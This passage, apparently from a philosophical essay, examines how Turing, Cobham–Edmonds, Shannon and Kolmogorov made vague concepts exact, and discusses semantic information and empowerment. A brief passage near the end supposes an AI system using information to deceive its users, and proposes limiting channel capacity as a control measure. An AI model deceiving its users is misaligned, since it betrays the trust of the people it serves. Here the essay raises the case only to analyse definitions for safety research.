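The vagueness of the notion on one side of the thesis doesn't rule out a proof, although Kleene thought it did. Elliott Mendelson pointed out that everyone accepts the argument that a person can carry out whatever a Turing machine can, and that argument involves the same vague notion.

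Robin Gandy held that Turing had outlined a proof of a theorem that if human computers work as he described, a Turing machine can compute anything they can. In 2008 Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's description into four axioms. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a different set the same year. They treated a computation as a sequence of separate states, each of which determines the next, and required that it start with nothing beyond basic arithmetic. They proved from these axioms that any function computed this way is recursive, and called this a proof of Church's thesis. In 2013 Saul Kripke argued that a computation is a special kind of deduction, so the thesis follows from a theorem of Gödel's if first-order logic can express every step of a mathematical argument.

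The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises what I take to be the decisive difficulty.

A proof from axioms convinces only those who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculation correctly, and that claim is a new thesis of the same kind as the old one. Gandy's theorem is conditional in this way, and nobody has removed the condition. Turing anticipated this when he wrote that all arguments for his definition were bound to be appeals to intuition, and he later placed a closely related claim somewhere "between a theorem and a definition".

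Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, doubts that there was a definite concept for the axioms to describe. He argues that computability in the early 1930s had open texture, Friedrich Waismann's term for a concept whose established use leaves some new cases undecided. "Mother" proved to have open texture once one woman could supply the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up. Mathematicians had not settled whether a function is computable if nobody could ever finish the calculation. For example, nobody could ever calculate the value of Ackermann's function for an input as small as (5, 5). They had also not settled how to treat functions that lack a value for some inputs, as the square root does among whole numbers. Today's definition allows a procedure to run forever on such inputs, but Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that the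 procedure ought to register that there is no value. Shapiro replies that earlier usage supported neither answer, and that today's definition proved fruitful.

If Shapiro is right, the axioms themselves partly make the notion of computability precise. *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure* (De Benedetto, 2021) gives this some support. It finds that Sieg's axioms and those of Dershowitz and Gurevich make two different notions exact, one going back to Turing's account of a person calculating and the other to Kolmogorov's account of an algorithm. But the choices were not arbitrary, because Hilbert's problem gave logicians a good reason to ignore limits of time and paper. A proof that no procedure exists is stronger when more things count as procedures.

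The thesis is also narrower than people often suppose, since it concerns only what a person can calculate by rote. A machine might in principle do more. If it took half as long over each step as over the step before, it would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first, and could solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines. Gandy therefore gave a separate argument about machines in 1980, which assumes that signals travel at a limited speed and that parts cannot be arbitrarily small. The convergence of definitions doesn't help show what machines can compute, because those were all definitions of effective methods.

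### Computing in a reasonable time

Once electronic computers existed, people wanted to know what they could calculate in practice. In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately suggested an answer now known as the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. It identifies feasible computation with the class P, which contains the problems that some Turing machine can solve in at most about nᵏ steps, where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number. For an input of 100 symbols, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

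P is a good definition of feasible computation for two reasons. First, it doesn't depend on which of the usual machine designs we choose. A machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a word of length n reads the same backwards, while a machine with several tapes needs only about n, so a limit of about n steps would admit different problems on different machines. Second, running one feasible procedure inside another should also be feasible, and P allows this because the product of two polynomials is a polynomial.

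However, P matches ordinary judgement much less closely than Turing's definition does. A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but nobody could use it. Defenders answer that such procedures rarely arise for problems people care about, and that once someone finds a polynomial method, faster ones tend to follow. Edmonds's method for pairing off the points of a network took about V²E steps, for V points and E links, and later methods need about √V·E. With 10,000 points, that is roughly a million times fewer steps. In other cases, people's judgements conflict. Most would call it feasible to compute the nth Fibonacci number by repeated addition. But if n has 30 binary digits, the answer can have several hundred million digits, so just writing it down takes exponentially many steps in the length of the input.

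Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, tried to support P with the kind of argument that Turing gave. They imagined his human computer with only a feasible amount of paper and a feasible number of steps. Turing's analysis then yields a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but it doesn't show that a feasible limit must be polynomial. Their versions of Gandy's and Kripke's arguments don't show this either. Turing avoided the problem because he needed only the distinction between finite and infinite, so his argument works whatever the values of B and L are, whereas an account of feasibility has to say where the limit lies.

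Ladha and colleagues also claim that no such argument could single out P without settling hard mathematical questions. Suppose that the human computer may toss coins and make occasional mistakes. The natural explicatum is then BPP, the class of problems that a machine with random bits can solve in polynomial time with at least a 2/3 probability of being right. Most computer scientists believe that BPP and P are the same class, but as of July 2026 this was unproved. Ladha and colleagues think that an argument that feasible computation must be P would have to settle the matter. This seems less convincing than their first result, because one could argue that feasible computation is P without coins and BPP with them, and leave open whether the two classes coincide. A reason to equate feasible time with polynomial time is still missing.

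### The score on Carnap's criteria

Turing's definition is as exact as any in mathematics, and simple enough that a complete example fits in four lines. It is also fruitful. Besides leading to the results on halting and the decision problem, it gave Gödel a general definition of a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. This let him extend his incompleteness theorems, originally about one particular system, to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic.

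Turing's definition meets Carnap's similarity criterion well but not perfectly. It covers every known case of calculation by rote, but ignores whether people could finish the calculation in practice. A subtler gap is that a Turing machine handles strings of symbols, so it computes a function of numbers only relative to a notation for them. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis*, points out that there are uncountably many such notations, many of them very odd. One could, for instance, begin the numeral for every machine that halts on a blank tape with 1 and every other numeral with 0. A machine could then "solve" that halting problem by reading one digit. An obvious way to exclude such notations is to require that people can compute with them, but this relies on the concept being analyzed. Rescorla accepts Church's thesis but concludes that Turing's account is circular as an analysis of computing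 with numbers. In Carnap's terms this is a minor defect, since mathematicians who use ordinary numerals never run into it.

P is just as exact and less similar to its explicandum, but it has been very fruitful. Cryptographers have even built a definition of knowledge on it, in which knowing something means having the solution to a problem that is infeasible to solve but easy to check. This is far from what philosophers mean by knowledge, but it lets cryptographers design proofs that a person holds a secret without revealing the secret.

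## What did Shannon leave out to define information?

Turing's definition of computability convinced logicians because he started from what people do when they calculate. Claude Shannon's definition of information, by contrast, does not match what people ordinarily mean by the word, and he never claimed it did. By his measure, a source of random letters produces more information than a writer of good English. Engineers adopted the definition anyway, because Shannon could use it to prove how far anyone can compress a message and how fast anyone can send one reliably. He obtained an exact and fruitful concept by leaving out a large part of the vague one.

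### The telegraph engineers' problem

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, wanted to send more messages over the same wires. Increasing the power failed over long distances because each amplifier on the line amplified the noise as well. To compare other methods, engineers needed a single measure of how much a line could carry that worked for Morse code, speech and pictures.

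In 1924 Harry Nyquist, an engineer at AT&T, worked out how the speed of a telegraph depends on the number of current levels that the sender can use. With m levels, the speed is proportional to log m. Four levels therefore allow twice the speed of two, and it takes eight to triple it. Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs generalised this in 1928. A sender who picks n symbols, one after another, from an alphabet of s symbols can produce sⁿ different messages. Hartley measured the information by the logarithm of that number:

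H = log sⁿ = n log s.

The logarithm makes the measure add up as people expect. Two punched cards allow far more than twice as many different messages as one, but people think of them as storing twice as much.

*Information Theory*, a chapter of James Gleick's 2011 history of the subject, recounts that Hartley deliberately set aside "psychological factors". But his formula ignores noise and treats all symbols as equally likely. Telegraphers already knew that some letters are more common than others, since Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot and the rare Q a much longer signal.

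Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, dealt with both problems. He granted that messages usually have a meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". He reasoned that engineers have to design a system before they know which of the possible messages a customer will choose, so it must work for all of them. The design depends on the possible messages and their probabilities, so a declaration of war and a birthday greeting can require the same capacity on a telegraph line.

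### Measuring uncertainty

Shannon wanted a measure H of how uncertain we are about which of several events will happen when we know only their probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. He set three conditions for H to meet.

1. H changes continuously with the probabilities.
2. If all the possibilities are equally likely, H increases with their number.
3. If we split a choice into two successive choices, the original H equals the H of the first choice plus the average H of the second.

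He illustrated the third condition with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can first choose between the first outcome and the other two, at even odds. Half the time we then have to choose between the remaining two, whose probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. So

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

Only one kind of formula meets all three conditions. Let A(n) be the uncertainty among n equally likely possibilities. A choice among sᵐ such possibilities is the same as m successive choices among s, so A(sᵐ) = m A(s). The only increasing functions with this property have the form A(n) = K log n, where K is a positive constant.

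Now divide N equally likely possibilities into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. The probability of group i is pᵢ = nᵢ/N. Picking one possibility is the same as picking a group and then a member of it, so by the third condition

K log N = H(p₁, p₂, …) + K Σ pᵢ log nᵢ.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can rearrange this as

H = −K Σ pᵢ log (nᵢ/N) = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The first condition extends the result to probabilities that are not ratios of whole numbers. K only sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a name Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. Shannon called H entropy because physicists already used that word for a quantity with the same formula.

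A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time,

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

### Two limits that nobody can beat

Suppose someone wants to record a long series of tosses of the biased coin in binary digits. One digit per toss is enough, but wasteful. They could group the tosses in pairs and write 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. Two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, so this code uses 1.29 digits per pair on average, or 0.645 per toss. The best code for groups of three uses about 0.533 per toss.

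Shannon's source coding theorem gives the limit of this process. By coding longer groups, one can get as close as one likes to an average of 0.469 digits per toss, but no code that always lets one recover the series can do better. In 1,000 tosses, about 900 will almost certainly be heads. Only about 2⁴⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible series have about 900 heads, so a label of about 469 digits can identify any one of them. The other series can have longer labels because they hardly ever occur.

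To measure how much information a noisy line transmits, Shannon subtracted the recipient's remaining uncertainty about the original message from the information sent. He imagined a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 81 bits per second, so the line transmits 919. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990, but this ignores the fact that the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. If half the digits were wrong, the same subtraction would give 500 bits per second, although the recipient could do equally well by tossing a coin.

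The capacity of a channel is the largest value that this difference can reach, whatever the source of the input. If X is the input and Y the output,

C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)].

The quantity in brackets is the mutual information that Wentworth recommended for detecting leaks. If a channel flips one digit in ten at random, the recipient is as uncertain about whether each digit was flipped as about a toss of the biased coin. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per use.

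Engineers could already reduce errors by repetition. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority cuts this channel's error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent, but the message takes three times as long. Five repetitions cut it to 0.9 per cent, at a fifth of the original speed. Shannon's noisy channel theorem proves that errors can be brought close to zero without also bringing the speed close to zero, contrary to what one would expect. Some code makes errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, which is 0.531 bits per use here, but no code can do so above capacity.

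To prove the first half, Shannon considered codes picked at random. Suppose the sender uses blocks of n digits and picks 2ᴿⁿ of the 2ⁿ possible blocks as code words, so that the rate is R bits per digit. For any block that arrives, about 2^(0.469n) blocks could plausibly have produced it. The expected number of wrong code words among them is about

2ᴿⁿ × 2^(0.469n) / 2ⁿ = 2^((R − 0.531)n).

If R is below 0.531, this shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. Random codes therefore do well on average, so at least one code must do well. The proof doesn't identify a practical code, and engineers did not find one that came close to the limit until the 1990s.

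### Why the poor fit did not matter

Shannon wrote that the three conditions were in no way necessary for his theory and served mainly to make his definitions plausible. He added: "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." He also called the noisy channel results the main justification for his definition of capacity. In Carnap's terms, he relied on fruitfulness and treated similarity as helpful but not required.

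Shannon's measure bears little similarity to the everyday concept of information. If someone picks at random from the 26 letters and the space, each symbol carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50 per cent redundant, so a symbol of English text carries about half as much. A machine that prints the digits of π produces no information, because every digit is determined in advance. Entropy is a property of a source, not of a single message; Kolmogorov later proposed a measure for individual strings. These results are absurd if information is what one learns from reading, but right for someone paying for the line, because random letters take up more of its capacity.

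Shannon's colleague Robert Fano thought the name "information theory" was a mistake. "It's the transmission of information, not information," he complained, as quoted in *TMI*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon. Shannon wrote in 1950 that no single concept of information was likely to serve every purpose.

### Attempts to put meaning back

In Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished three problems: whether symbols are transmitted accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether they affect what the recipient does. Shannon had addressed only the first.

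In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Carnap and Bar-Hillel addressed meaning and presented their work as an explication. They asked how much a sentence rules out. In their example, a census of three people records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person falls into one of four classes, so there are 4³ = 64 possible results. "The first person is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in 4 of these and rules out the other 60.

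If p is the probability that a sentence is true, before any evidence, they proposed two measures of its information:

cont = 1 − p and inf = log₂ (1/p).

If all 64 results are equally probable, the sentence has a cont of 60/64, or about 0.94, and an inf of 4 bits. They needed both measures because each adds up under different conditions. "The first person is male" and "the second person is male" each have a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. Together they have an inf of 2 bits but a cont of only 0.75, because some results conflict with both sentences and are counted only once.

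By either measure, a contradiction carries the most information, because it rules out everything. Its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and wrote that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". At the other extreme, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, because it rules out nothing.

They explained the second result by describing an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics, and compared this receiver to the ideal gas of physics. They conceded that the sum could be very informative to some people in what they called a psychological sense. The comparison is a little generous. Jaakko Hintikka later extended their theory from a very simple logic to full first-order logic, where nobody could program such a receiver because Hilbert's decision problem has no solution.

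The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes how the philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to repair the first problem. He required information to be true, and measured how informative a statement is by its distance θ from the situation it describes:

ι = 1 − θ².

A perfectly accurate description has θ = 0 and scores 1. A logical truth has θ = 1 and a contradiction has θ = −1, so both score 0. This removes the paradox of the contradiction, but mathematics still carries no information by this measure.

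Requiring information to be true also has a drawback. If exactly 200 guests are coming to a dinner, a caterer would learn more from the false statement that 201 are coming than from the true statement that between 100 and 200 are. Floridi can say that the false statement is informative without being information, but other philosophers prefer to measure closeness to the truth and let false statements carry information. They can argue about which definition better fits ordinary usage, but neither side has a result like Shannon's limits that would give outsiders a reason to care.

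Engineers have since found a use for one of the features that troubled philosophers. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) points out that Shannon, Carnap and Bar-Hillel all saw that a sentence conveys nothing if the receiver can deduce it from what they already know, but did not explore what this implies for communication. A sender can save bits by leaving out whatever the receiver can work out. Luis Lastras and colleagues at IBM calculated the limit of this saving, as IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* explains. They found that the message that uses the fewest bits can reveal more than the sender intended, which may be a security risk. Correcting a false belief can also take far more bits than filling a gap in someone's knowledge, although *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit* (2025), an earlier version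 of the work, calls its model of misinformation an unrealistic cartoon. An ideal reasoner, which deduces everything that follows from what it knows, is a reasonable model of a computer receiving messages but a poor one of a student learning arithmetic.

Researchers still disagree about whether meaning needs a theory of its own. In *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, Lu (2025) argues that adding to Shannon's theory is enough. Engineers who accept imperfect copies must decide how bad each error is, and Lu would base that decision on how true a label is of each case. For example, a satellite navigation pointer is nearly true of places close to it and less true of places farther away. Lu concedes that the theory can't yet represent complex data as well as deep learning does.

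### Information that keeps something alive

Carnap and Bar-Hillel measured what a sentence rules out, regardless of who reads it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, instead defined meaningful information relative to a particular system, as the information about its surroundings that the system needs to keep existing.

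Their test is to scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system becomes less likely to survive. If we swap rocks between fields, they last as long as before. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean is about as likely to still exist an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to starve if we move it to a different forest. By this test, the bird has a lot of meaningful information, and the rock and the hurricane have very little.

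To make this exact, Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by the negative entropy of the system's states, because something that stays intact stays within a small range of states. They then look for the scrambling that removes the most mutual information without reducing survival. The mutual information that remains is the semantic information, and the rest is "meaningless bits". If a bird's memory holds one bit about where its food is and one bit about something irrelevant to survival, only the first is semantic. Information can also have negative value, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

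Others have begun to apply the definition. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reports that some of a simulated foraging creature's correlations with its environment did not affect its survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) adapts the framework to drug delivery design. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises work by Maurizio Magarini, who found that bacteria following a chemical trail can survive as well as possible without maximising mutual information. These results are modest, but they show that the definition can distinguish how useful information is from how much of it there is.

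The answer still depends on where the investigator draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings, over what period they measure, and what range of starting conditions they consider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the choices that maximise semantic information. They also propose that a system is an agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, so searching for those choices could identify agents automatically, though they left that search to future work.

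### Shannon's warning

By the mid-1950s, researchers were applying information theory to subjects as far from telephony as birdsong, and mentioning the theory helped them get funding. In 1953 *Fortune* compared it with relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had seen a draft and asked for a more modest opening. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether the group should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

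Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial called "The Bandwagon", which *TMI* quotes at length. He thought many of his concepts would prove useful in other fields, and that some results were already promising. But he cautioned that researchers seldom uncover more than a few of nature's secrets at once, and that applying his concepts elsewhere was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". It required slow work with hypotheses and experiments.

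The philosopher of science John Norton sees the same mistake in physics today. In *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (2026), he objects to inferring a deep link between information and heat from the formula they share. When a single gas molecule moves freely in a box, the probability that it is in the left half reflects how often it goes there. If a partition traps it in one half, so that the box can store a 0 or a 1, the probability reflects only our ignorance of which half it is in. The entropy formula gives the same number in both cases, but Norton argues that this is no more evidence of a deep link than a shared average would be. His view is controversial, since a large literature defends the link. If he is right, Kolchinsky and Wolpert lose one of their reasons for measuring survival by entropy, but they keep another, which is that living things stay within a small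 range of states.

### What would a definition of agency leave out?

A researcher who wanted to repeat Shannon's success would look for a part of agency they could measure without knowing what the agent wants. One candidate is empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a system's actions to their effects. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) combines empowerment with a requirement that the agent can maintain itself. In the paper's simulations, empowerment rose with the agent's skill and collapsed when noise made maintenance too hard.

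Capacity is a maximum over all possible inputs, so it doesn't depend on which actions the agent actually chooses, just as Shannon's measure doesn't depend on the actual message. A surgeon and a poisoner with the same access to a patient have the same empowerment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition includes a goal, but the goal is always survival. If an AI system uses information to deceive its users, and this doesn't affect whether the system continues to exist, that information counts as meaningless.

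Shannon could leave out meaning because the people at each end of the line supplied it. Nobody supplies an AI system's goals in this way, and much of the alignment problem is finding out what those goals are. A definition of agency that leaves out goals therefore omits what safety researchers need to know.

It could still be useful for AI safety. Shannon's engineers wanted a system that would work whatever the message, and similarly, a safety engineer who can't discover an AI's goals may want a limit that holds whatever they are. Restricting the capacity of the channel between the AI and the outside world would provide such a limit. The AI could then send fewer different signals, but each could still do as much harm. IBM Research gives the example of a collision-avoidance system that tells a self-driving car to brake, a signal that needs only one bit but could kill someone if it is wrong.

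## What did Kolmogorov's axioms settle about probability?

Shannon's formulas start from probabilities, but he never had to say what a probability is. Fifteen years earlier, Andrey Kolmogorov had published axioms that fix how probabilities combine. Nearly all mathematicians now work from them, yet people still disagree about whether a probability is a frequency, a degree of belief or something else. Soares called Kolmogorov's work a particularly good analogy for agent foundations, so it matters which questions about probability he settled.

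### Three answers to one question

For two hundred years, mathematicians defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens divided by the number of all equally likely cases. Three of a die's six faces are even, so the probability of rolling an even number is 1/2. For continuous quantities, they used ratios of lengths or areas instead.

The weak point is the phrase "equally likely", because it already means "having the same probability". In an 1889 textbook, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how probable it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre.

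- Pick two points at random on the circumference and join them. If one corner of the triangle is at the first point, the second must fall on the opposite third of the circumference. The answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random direction from the centre and a random distance between 0 and 1, and draw the chord at right angles there. The distance must be less than 1/2, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It must lie in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

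In 1900 Hilbert included finding axioms for probability in his list of open problems. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1912 that one could hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability.

Soares exaggerates when he describes Kolmogorov as ending centuries of paradox. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, show that Poincaré and Émile Borel could resolve several of Bertrand's puzzles with the old definition of probability. Much of the mathematics Kolmogorov used also existed already. Borel and Henri Lebesgue had developed measure theory, a general account of length and area, around 1900, and Maurice Fréchet had extended it beyond geometry in 1915. Kolmogorov mainly synthesized this work, and he showed in 62 pages that nothing more was needed.

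### The axioms

Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950; first published in German in 1933) starts with a set E of possible outcomes. An event is a set of these outcomes. If we toss a coin twice, E contains HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses agree" is {HH, TT}. If A and B are events, then "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B" must be events too. Each event A has a probability P(A), a number that obeys four rules.

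1. P(A) ≥ 0.
2. P(E) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both happen, P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
4. If each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0.

Kolmogorov counted six axioms because he listed the conditions on events separately. Given the others, the last rule is equivalent to countable additivity, which extends the third rule to infinite lists of events:

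P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …, if no two of them can happen together.

He defined the conditional probability of B given A as

P(B | A) = P(A ∩ B) / P(A), if P(A) > 0.

For a fair die, the probability of a 2 given an even number is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The axioms don't settle whether a die is fair. Infinitely many assignments of probabilities to its faces satisfy them, and Kolmogorov called his system incomplete for this reason, since different problems need different assignments. Bertrand's question is therefore underspecified, because his three procedures define three different measures on the set of chords and "at random" doesn't determine which one to use. Under the axioms, nobody can calculate the probability without first stating the measure. Bertrand himself had called a similar problem ill posed.

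The appropriate measure depends on how the chords are produced. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later considered straws thrown from a distance onto a circle on the floor. He argued that the answer should not change if the circle were slightly larger or further to one side, and that only the measure that gives 1/2 meets this condition. His argument is good for the straw case, but it relies on a condition that the axioms don't supply.

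### What mathematicians could prove

Jacob Bernoulli had proved by 1713 that the proportion of heads in a long series of fair tosses is very probably close to 1/2. The strong law of large numbers is the stronger result that Sₙ/n converges to 1/2 with probability 1, where Sₙ is the number of heads in the first n tosses. Convergence depends on the whole infinite series, so we cannot obtain its probability by adding up finitely many cases.

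After n tosses, the probability that the proportion of heads is at least 0.1 away from 1/2 is at most 1,875/n². The probability that this ever happens after toss N is at most the sum of these terms for all n > N, which is less than 1,875/N. This probability is below 0.2 per cent when N is a million, and it shrinks towards zero as N increases. The same argument works for any positive distance in place of 0.1. Only the step that adds infinitely many probabilities needs countable additivity.

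Borel had stated the strong law of large numbers for coin tosses in 1909 and more or less proved it. Kolmogorov published his definitive version in 1930, three years before the axioms. The axioms then gave the law and many related results a common setting, in which mathematicians no longer had to justify each passage to infinity separately.

They also provided a basis for the theory of random processes, such as the path of a pollen grain jostled by water molecules. The path has a random position at each of infinitely many moments. Kolmogorov proved that the joint probabilities for every finite set of moments determine a probability measure for the whole process, as long as they agree with one another. The result still had a serious gap, because this measure does not define a probability that the path is continuous. Shafer and Vovk credit the American mathematician Joseph Doob with the definitive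 treatment, twenty years later, and report that Kolmogorov's framework became dominant only after the Second World War.

Kolmogorov credited the concept of independence, rather than the axioms, with making probability a science of its own, since mathematically the axioms describe a special case of measure theory. Two events are independent when P(A ∩ B) = P(A) P(B). With exact definitions, one can show that three events can be independent in pairs without being independent together. In an example Kolmogorov took from Sergei Bernstein, the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, and the events are A = {1, 2}, B = {1, 3} and C = {1, 4}. Each event has probability 1/2 and each pair occurs together with probability 1/4, so the events are independent in pairs. But all three also occur together with probability 1/4, and full independence would require 1/8.

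### What are the numbers about?

Suppose we divide a field into plots and let P be each plot's share of the total area. P satisfies all the axioms, though nothing is left to chance. The Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky had therefore proposed in 1922 to drop the word "probability" from the mathematics and call the numbers "valences". Kolmogorov kept the word, but accepted that his axioms had unlimited interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that the philosophers who compare these interpretations may really be doing explication.

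Kolmogorov had frequencies in mind. If an event happens m times in n trials, its frequency m/n is at least 0, and it is 1 if the event always happens. If two events exclude each other, the frequency with which either happens is the sum of their frequencies. He linked the mathematics to experience by two principles. In a long series of trials, an event's frequency is practically certain to be close to its probability, and an event with a very small probability is practically certain not to happen in a single trial.

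Insurers and physicists can measure frequencies, but a probability cannot simply be the frequency in an actual series, since a fair coin tossed 101 times cannot land heads exactly half the time. Some frequentists, including Richard von Mises, instead used the limit of the frequency in an infinite series. Nobody can observe such a limit, and limiting frequencies can violate countable additivity. In the series 1, 2, 3, … every number has a limiting frequency of 0, yet some number turns up every time. It is also hard to assign a probability to a single case, because one person belongs to many groups with different death rates, and the frequencies don't determine which group to use.

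Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti identified probability with degree of belief, as shown by the bets a person will accept. On this view, probability can apply to a single event, as in "the Democrats will probably win the next election". The view also gives a reason to obey the addition rule. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't, has spent £1.20 to receive £1 whatever the weather. The main objection is that two people with the same evidence can put the probability of rain at 0.1 and 0.9 without either breaking an axiom. Defenders reply that people who start from different opinions tend to agree as evidence accumulates. This is true under fairly general conditions but doesn't help much when evidence is scarce.

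Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. A single radium atom can then have an objective probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year, regardless of what anyone believes or what other atoms do. The difficulty, named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that the calculus also gives probabilities for causes given their effects. An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* can illustrate this. Three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4, 2 and 4 per cent are faulty. That makes 40, 40 and 120 faulty items, so the probability that a faulty item came from the third machine is 120/200, or 0.6. This probability doesn't seem to be a propensity, because a faulty item has no tendency to have come from a particular machine. Either propensities don't obey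 the axioms, or some probabilities are not propensities. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, records that Donald Gillies denies it follows that propensities don't obey the axioms.

On the logical view, which John Maynard Keynes and Carnap held, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. This explains why it seems that the person who says 0.1 and the person who says 0.9 can't both be right. But calculating the degree of support requires a measure over the possibilities before any evidence comes in. Bertrand's problem then returns, because there are many ways to treat possibilities alike. Carnap spent much of his later career on an inductive logic that would supply such measures.

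The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) counts these four views and the classical ratio as five distinct concepts, and holds that none captures every legitimate use of the word "probability".

### Carnap's two concepts

Carnap thought that part of the quarrel came from using one word for two things. He called the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis probability₁, and long-run relative frequency probability₂. In an example from Maher, given in the Internet Encyclopedia, you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The probability₁ of heads is 1/2, because your evidence favours neither possibility, while the probability₂ is either 0 or 1. If you then see a head on one side, probability₁ rises to 1, but probability₂ doesn't change.

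According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap held that the truth of a statement about probability₁ depends only on logic and the chosen language, whereas statements about probability₂ are partly empirical. A frequentist and a logical theorist who give different numbers for the coin therefore need not disagree. People who accepted this distinction could still disagree about how to explicate each concept. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that there were two concepts but thought Carnap had picked the wrong pair, preferring degree of belief to degree of confirmation and objective chance to frequency.

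The interpretations of probability largely share the rules for combining probabilities, but they can give different numbers for the same coin. In computability theory, by contrast, independent definitions picked out exactly the same functions.

### Disputes about the axioms

De Finetti disputed one of the axioms themselves, rejecting the fourth, countable additivity, as a general requirement. In a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, someone might have no reason to favour any ticket. If all the tickets have the same probability, countable additivity makes the total either 0 or infinite, never 1. The fourth axiom therefore rules out an opinion that seems reasonable. If we keep only the first three, each ticket can have probability 0 while the whole lottery has probability 1.

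A lottery of this kind has a strange consequence, however. If two people each draw a ticket, each becomes certain on seeing their own number that the other's is higher, because only finitely many tickets have numbers as low as theirs. Kolmogorov wrote that he adopted his axiom "arbitrarily", because researchers had found it expedient. In Carnap's terms, he chose it for its fruitfulness. He didn't claim that it was true in principle, and he thought it almost impossible to explain what it means in experience, because we can observe only finitely many events.

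Conditional probability caused a different dispute, because the ratio P(A ∩ B) / P(A) is undefined when P(A) is 0. If a point falls at random on a globe, the probability that it lies on the equator is 0. But if we learn that it does, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Popper and the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi therefore took conditional probability as basic, as Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had done in 1940 and Carnap did in 1950. Rényi's system can even give all whole numbers equal weight. Given that a number is between 1 and 10, it is 3 with probability 1/10, although "it is 3" has no unconditional probability. These systems are also closer to older practice. Shafer and Vovk point out that earlier mathematicians looked for the probability of B after A directly in the world, and used it to work out the probability of A and B together.

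Kolmogorov had his own way of conditioning on events with probability 0, and the globe shows why such conditioning needs care. Suppose we learn that the point lies on a particular circle through both poles. Symmetry suggests that it is equally likely to lie anywhere on that circle, as it would be on the equator, so the probability that it lies within 30 degrees of the equator would be 1/3. But if we learn of the circle by measuring longitude, we have narrowed the point down to a thin wedge between neighbouring meridians, which is widest at the equator and shrinks to nothing at the poles. The probability is then 1/2. This discrepancy is now called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

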